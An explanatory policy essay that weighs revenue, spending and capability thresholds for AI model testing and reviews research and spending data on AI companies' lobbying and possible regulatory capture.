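A revenue test protects small companies well and is easy to check, because companies already keep accounts. But revenue has little to do with danger. A startup can publish a dangerous model before it has earned anything, and an open-weight developer might never earn much. Anthropic's test also counts only revenue "derived" from AI, which is hard to separate out when a software company adds an AI assistant to its ordinary subscriptions. If all the subscription money counted, an established software firm could meet the test after one $14 million training run. This is the most plausible way for the June framework to spread across Silicon Valley, as Sacks fears, though it would mostly reach large companies, not startups.

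Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a spending test in their essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Such a test covers a rich developer even if it has few customers or trains its final model cheaply. It would also cover some newcomers. Reflection, whose first model, Beam, is well behind the leaders, has signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion. Anthropic's test would cover it in any year when it spent more than $1 billion of that on research.

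Both financial thresholds would exempt a company that matched the leading models at low cost. Moonshot has come close to the leaders with far less money, and if its revenue and spending were below Anthropic's thresholds, its next Kimi model would face no tests under the June framework. Yet in July Amodei asked for tests on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The framework would cover all of those models only if capability could also trigger testing, regardless of a company's finances.

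Anthropic's framework allows for a capability threshold later, and California legislators once considered one. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of that bill, which Newsom vetoed, also covered models trained with less compute if they were likely to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. The clause anticipated gains in efficiency, but it would have covered much less expensive models. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could match the 2024 standard in 2026 for about $4 million. Many models at that level would be years behind the frontier, and similar ones would already be available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

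Defining the threshold by a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, makes more sense. But a developer does not know whether its model has such an ability until someone tests it, and testing costs money. A cheap screening test could keep the cost down. Suppose 100 developers each train one model a year and a full evaluation costs $5 million. Evaluating every model would cost $500 million. If each developer first ran a $100,000 screening test, and only five models showed signs of danger and needed a full evaluation, the total would be $35 million, with $10 million for screening and $25 million for full evaluations.

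A screening test will sometimes pass a dangerous model. The developer of a closed model could withdraw it once someone noticed the danger, but developers cannot recall published weights. Open-weight developers would therefore need either a stricter screening test or help paying for a fuller one.

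## What studies of industry influence have found

AI companies plainly try to influence the rules for their industry. Researchers have found it harder to show whether the attempts succeed, and whether the resulting rules are too strict or too weak.

Wei and colleagues, who interviewed AI policy experts in 2024, count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it is against the public interest and industry brought it about through a particular channel of influence. A bad law that no company sought doesn't count, and neither does lobbying that fails. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews.

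### How companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These came up most often:

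| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and events with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
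| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |

The counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Only four considered donations an important channel, though that might change after the 2026 elections.

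Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and helped develop a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles. They had shared 25 of these with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

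Researchers counted 249 instances of mechanisms of industry influence, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around the law. Of the articles they reviewed, 17% described companies ignoring existing laws and 14% described companies misinterpreting them, mostly in disputes over competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

These figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry jobs, the figures were 24% and 5%. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 cases they identified no mechanism in common before discussing their differences.

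Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also use "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a regulator. Most of the 249 instances are better understood as attempts at influence, or as conduct that might weaken regulation, than as proven cases of capture. These counts are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

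### Stricter rules or weaker ones

Only three of the people interviewed in 2024 discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because their products weren't commercially successful. The other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees feared instead that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and some worried that rules would pursue certain goals and neglect others.

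Both answers match the facts poorly now that the leading labs have large revenues to protect and Moonshot has come close to them with far less money. A former congressional staffer suggested a motive that fits the later cases better, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

The news study also found that pressure was mainly for weaker rules. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments that companies and officials used to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). All 11 favour fewer, later or voluntary rules, or more use of AI in government. But the Reuters sample starts five months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing and ends before most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

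*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety research can also help companies resist regulation. It describes a circular argument about testing. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but when legislators propose binding rules, they say the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei used the same word in 2024 to argue against overly prescriptive legislation in California. Companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

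Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. They analyse selected examples and cannot tell whether the companies' arguments changed any law. It is also legitimate to be cautious when a science is young. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for compulsory tests, which counts against the idea that it was using this argument to postpone regulation indefinitely. The leaked October draft fits Yew and Judge's account better, because it gave the government no power to set standards for evaluators.

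Yew and Judge apply the same scepticism to open models. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final act exempted much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, later sought open-source exceptions throughout California's SB 1047. Because "open source" has no settled meaning in AI, a company can try to define it to cover its own models. Such an exemption may still serve the public, since it also helps small developers. The EU's decision matches Google's request, but that doesn't show that Google caused it.

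### Do companies overwhelm regulators with information?

One theory of capture is that companies win by giving officials more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can usually send written comments. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 such consultations on AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

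Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They suggest that businesses rely more on their status and experience. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so some of the industry's evidence may reach officials through these associations.

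More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses were not unusual in this. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55% of these self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, a higher share than for universities.

The study can't show whether any comment influenced a rule, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. It also counts citations without accounting for their purpose, and a cited website could be a detailed technical report or an advertisement. Most importantly, public comments are only one channel of influence, and some of the most important decisions of 2026, including the August framework for reviewing models, did not go through public comment.

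### What the spending figures show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reported that in the second quarter Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gave a combined total of $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic spent just under $2 million.

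The labs and the chip maker Nvidia are catching up with the older companies. Nvidia's spending rose to $4.9 million in 2025, seven times the figure for 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta's spending hardly changed over the same year. (The totals depend on who does the counting. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Stan's imply no more than about $5.1 million.)

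Election spending is much larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The individual donors included Altman, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors. Some went to groups that do not have to name their donors, so official filings do not show the full total.

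The donors disagree about regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Some members of Congress told the newspaper that they suspected Anthropic of using safety to shut out its competitors.

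Those who oppose safety rules also have money at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, invests in AI startups, which would be worth less if rules slowed them down or raised their costs. Meta and Google would have to comply with many of the proposed rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by a16z.

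Alex Bores's campaign for Congress shows why spending is a poor measure of influence. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, while a fund linked to OpenAI and a16z attacked him. He lost the Democratic primary, so his supporters did not get the result they paid for. But his loss doesn't prove that the opposing fund's money worked, because he might have lost anyway.

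Small sums spent on lobbying can also be worthwhile even when they rarely change the outcome. Suppose a rule would cost a company $500 million, and $2 million of lobbying lowers the chance that it passes from 50% to 49%. The lobbying saves the company $5 million on average, more than it cost, although the rule still passes almost half the time. It would be hard to learn much about the lobbying's effect from only the company's spending and the final vote.

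The filings also show little about what companies asked for. OpenAI's second-quarter report listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, but these headings do not show whether the company wanted a rule strengthened, weakened or dropped. Meta's total includes lobbying on matters such as digital taxes and online safety, so it overstates what the company spent on AI lobbying.

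Timing can be misleading too. As Nvidia's lobbying grew, the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents this as one of several rewards for the big spenders. That may be correct, but establishing it would require evidence of what officials would have done without the lobbying.

### What would prove ladder-pulling

A convincing study of ladder-pulling would have to establish four things:

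1. An established company asked for a particular provision, or for a change that made a rule harder on newcomers.
2. Officials adopted it because of that request. Successive drafts, emails and records of meetings could help to show this.
3. Fewer companies then entered the market, or more of them left it, than would have done so without the rule.
4. The loss of competition outweighed any gain in safety. A rule that keeps a dangerous product off the market also reduces entry, and it should.

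Researchers could test the third point by comparing two similar countries. Suppose one adopts a licensing rule and the other doesn't, and the number of new developers each year falls from 20 to 12 in the first country and from 20 to 18 in the second. The second country's drop of two probably has some other cause, such as more expensive chips. The rule would then explain about six of the first country's drop of eight.

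This comparison is difficult for AI because developers sell across borders. California's law applies to companies based elsewhere, so developers in other states cannot serve as a control group. Researchers could instead check whether developers keep their training runs just below a legal threshold, which would show that the rule changes their behaviour. But developers seldom publish how much computing they use.

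The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to measure how a law affects entry. If an average of two newcomers reach the frontier each year, independently of one another, about 14% of years will have none by chance. One such year after a new law would therefore be very weak evidence of an effect. Three in a row would happen by chance only about 1 time in 400, so they would be strong evidence that something had changed, but researchers would still have to show that the law was responsible.

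None of the studies described here found a case of ladder-pulling in AI, and none measured market entry. Dickinson and Metcalf explain why the industry is vulnerable to capture, but their argument is theoretical. It may be too early to find a case of ladder-pulling, since California passed SB 53 only in September 2025 and Illinois's audits do not start until 2028. Reflection and other newcomers have released large models since SB 53 passed, but the law exempts companies with low revenue from its main duties, so their arrival is weak evidence of what a stricter rule would do.

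The best-documented requests are for weaker rules. OpenAI's 2022 objection to an amendment to the EU's AI Act meets the first condition for capture that weakens rules, and the text that Parliament later approved suggests that the second may also have been met. Neither document shows that the objection was decisive or that the public was worse off.

Evidence on whether established companies use regulation to block newcomers will stay limited if governments keep their decisions secret. Historians can count the petitions the Civil Aeronautics Board turned down, but if officials used the unpublished August framework to delay a newcomer's model at a competitor's suggestion, researchers might never learn of it.
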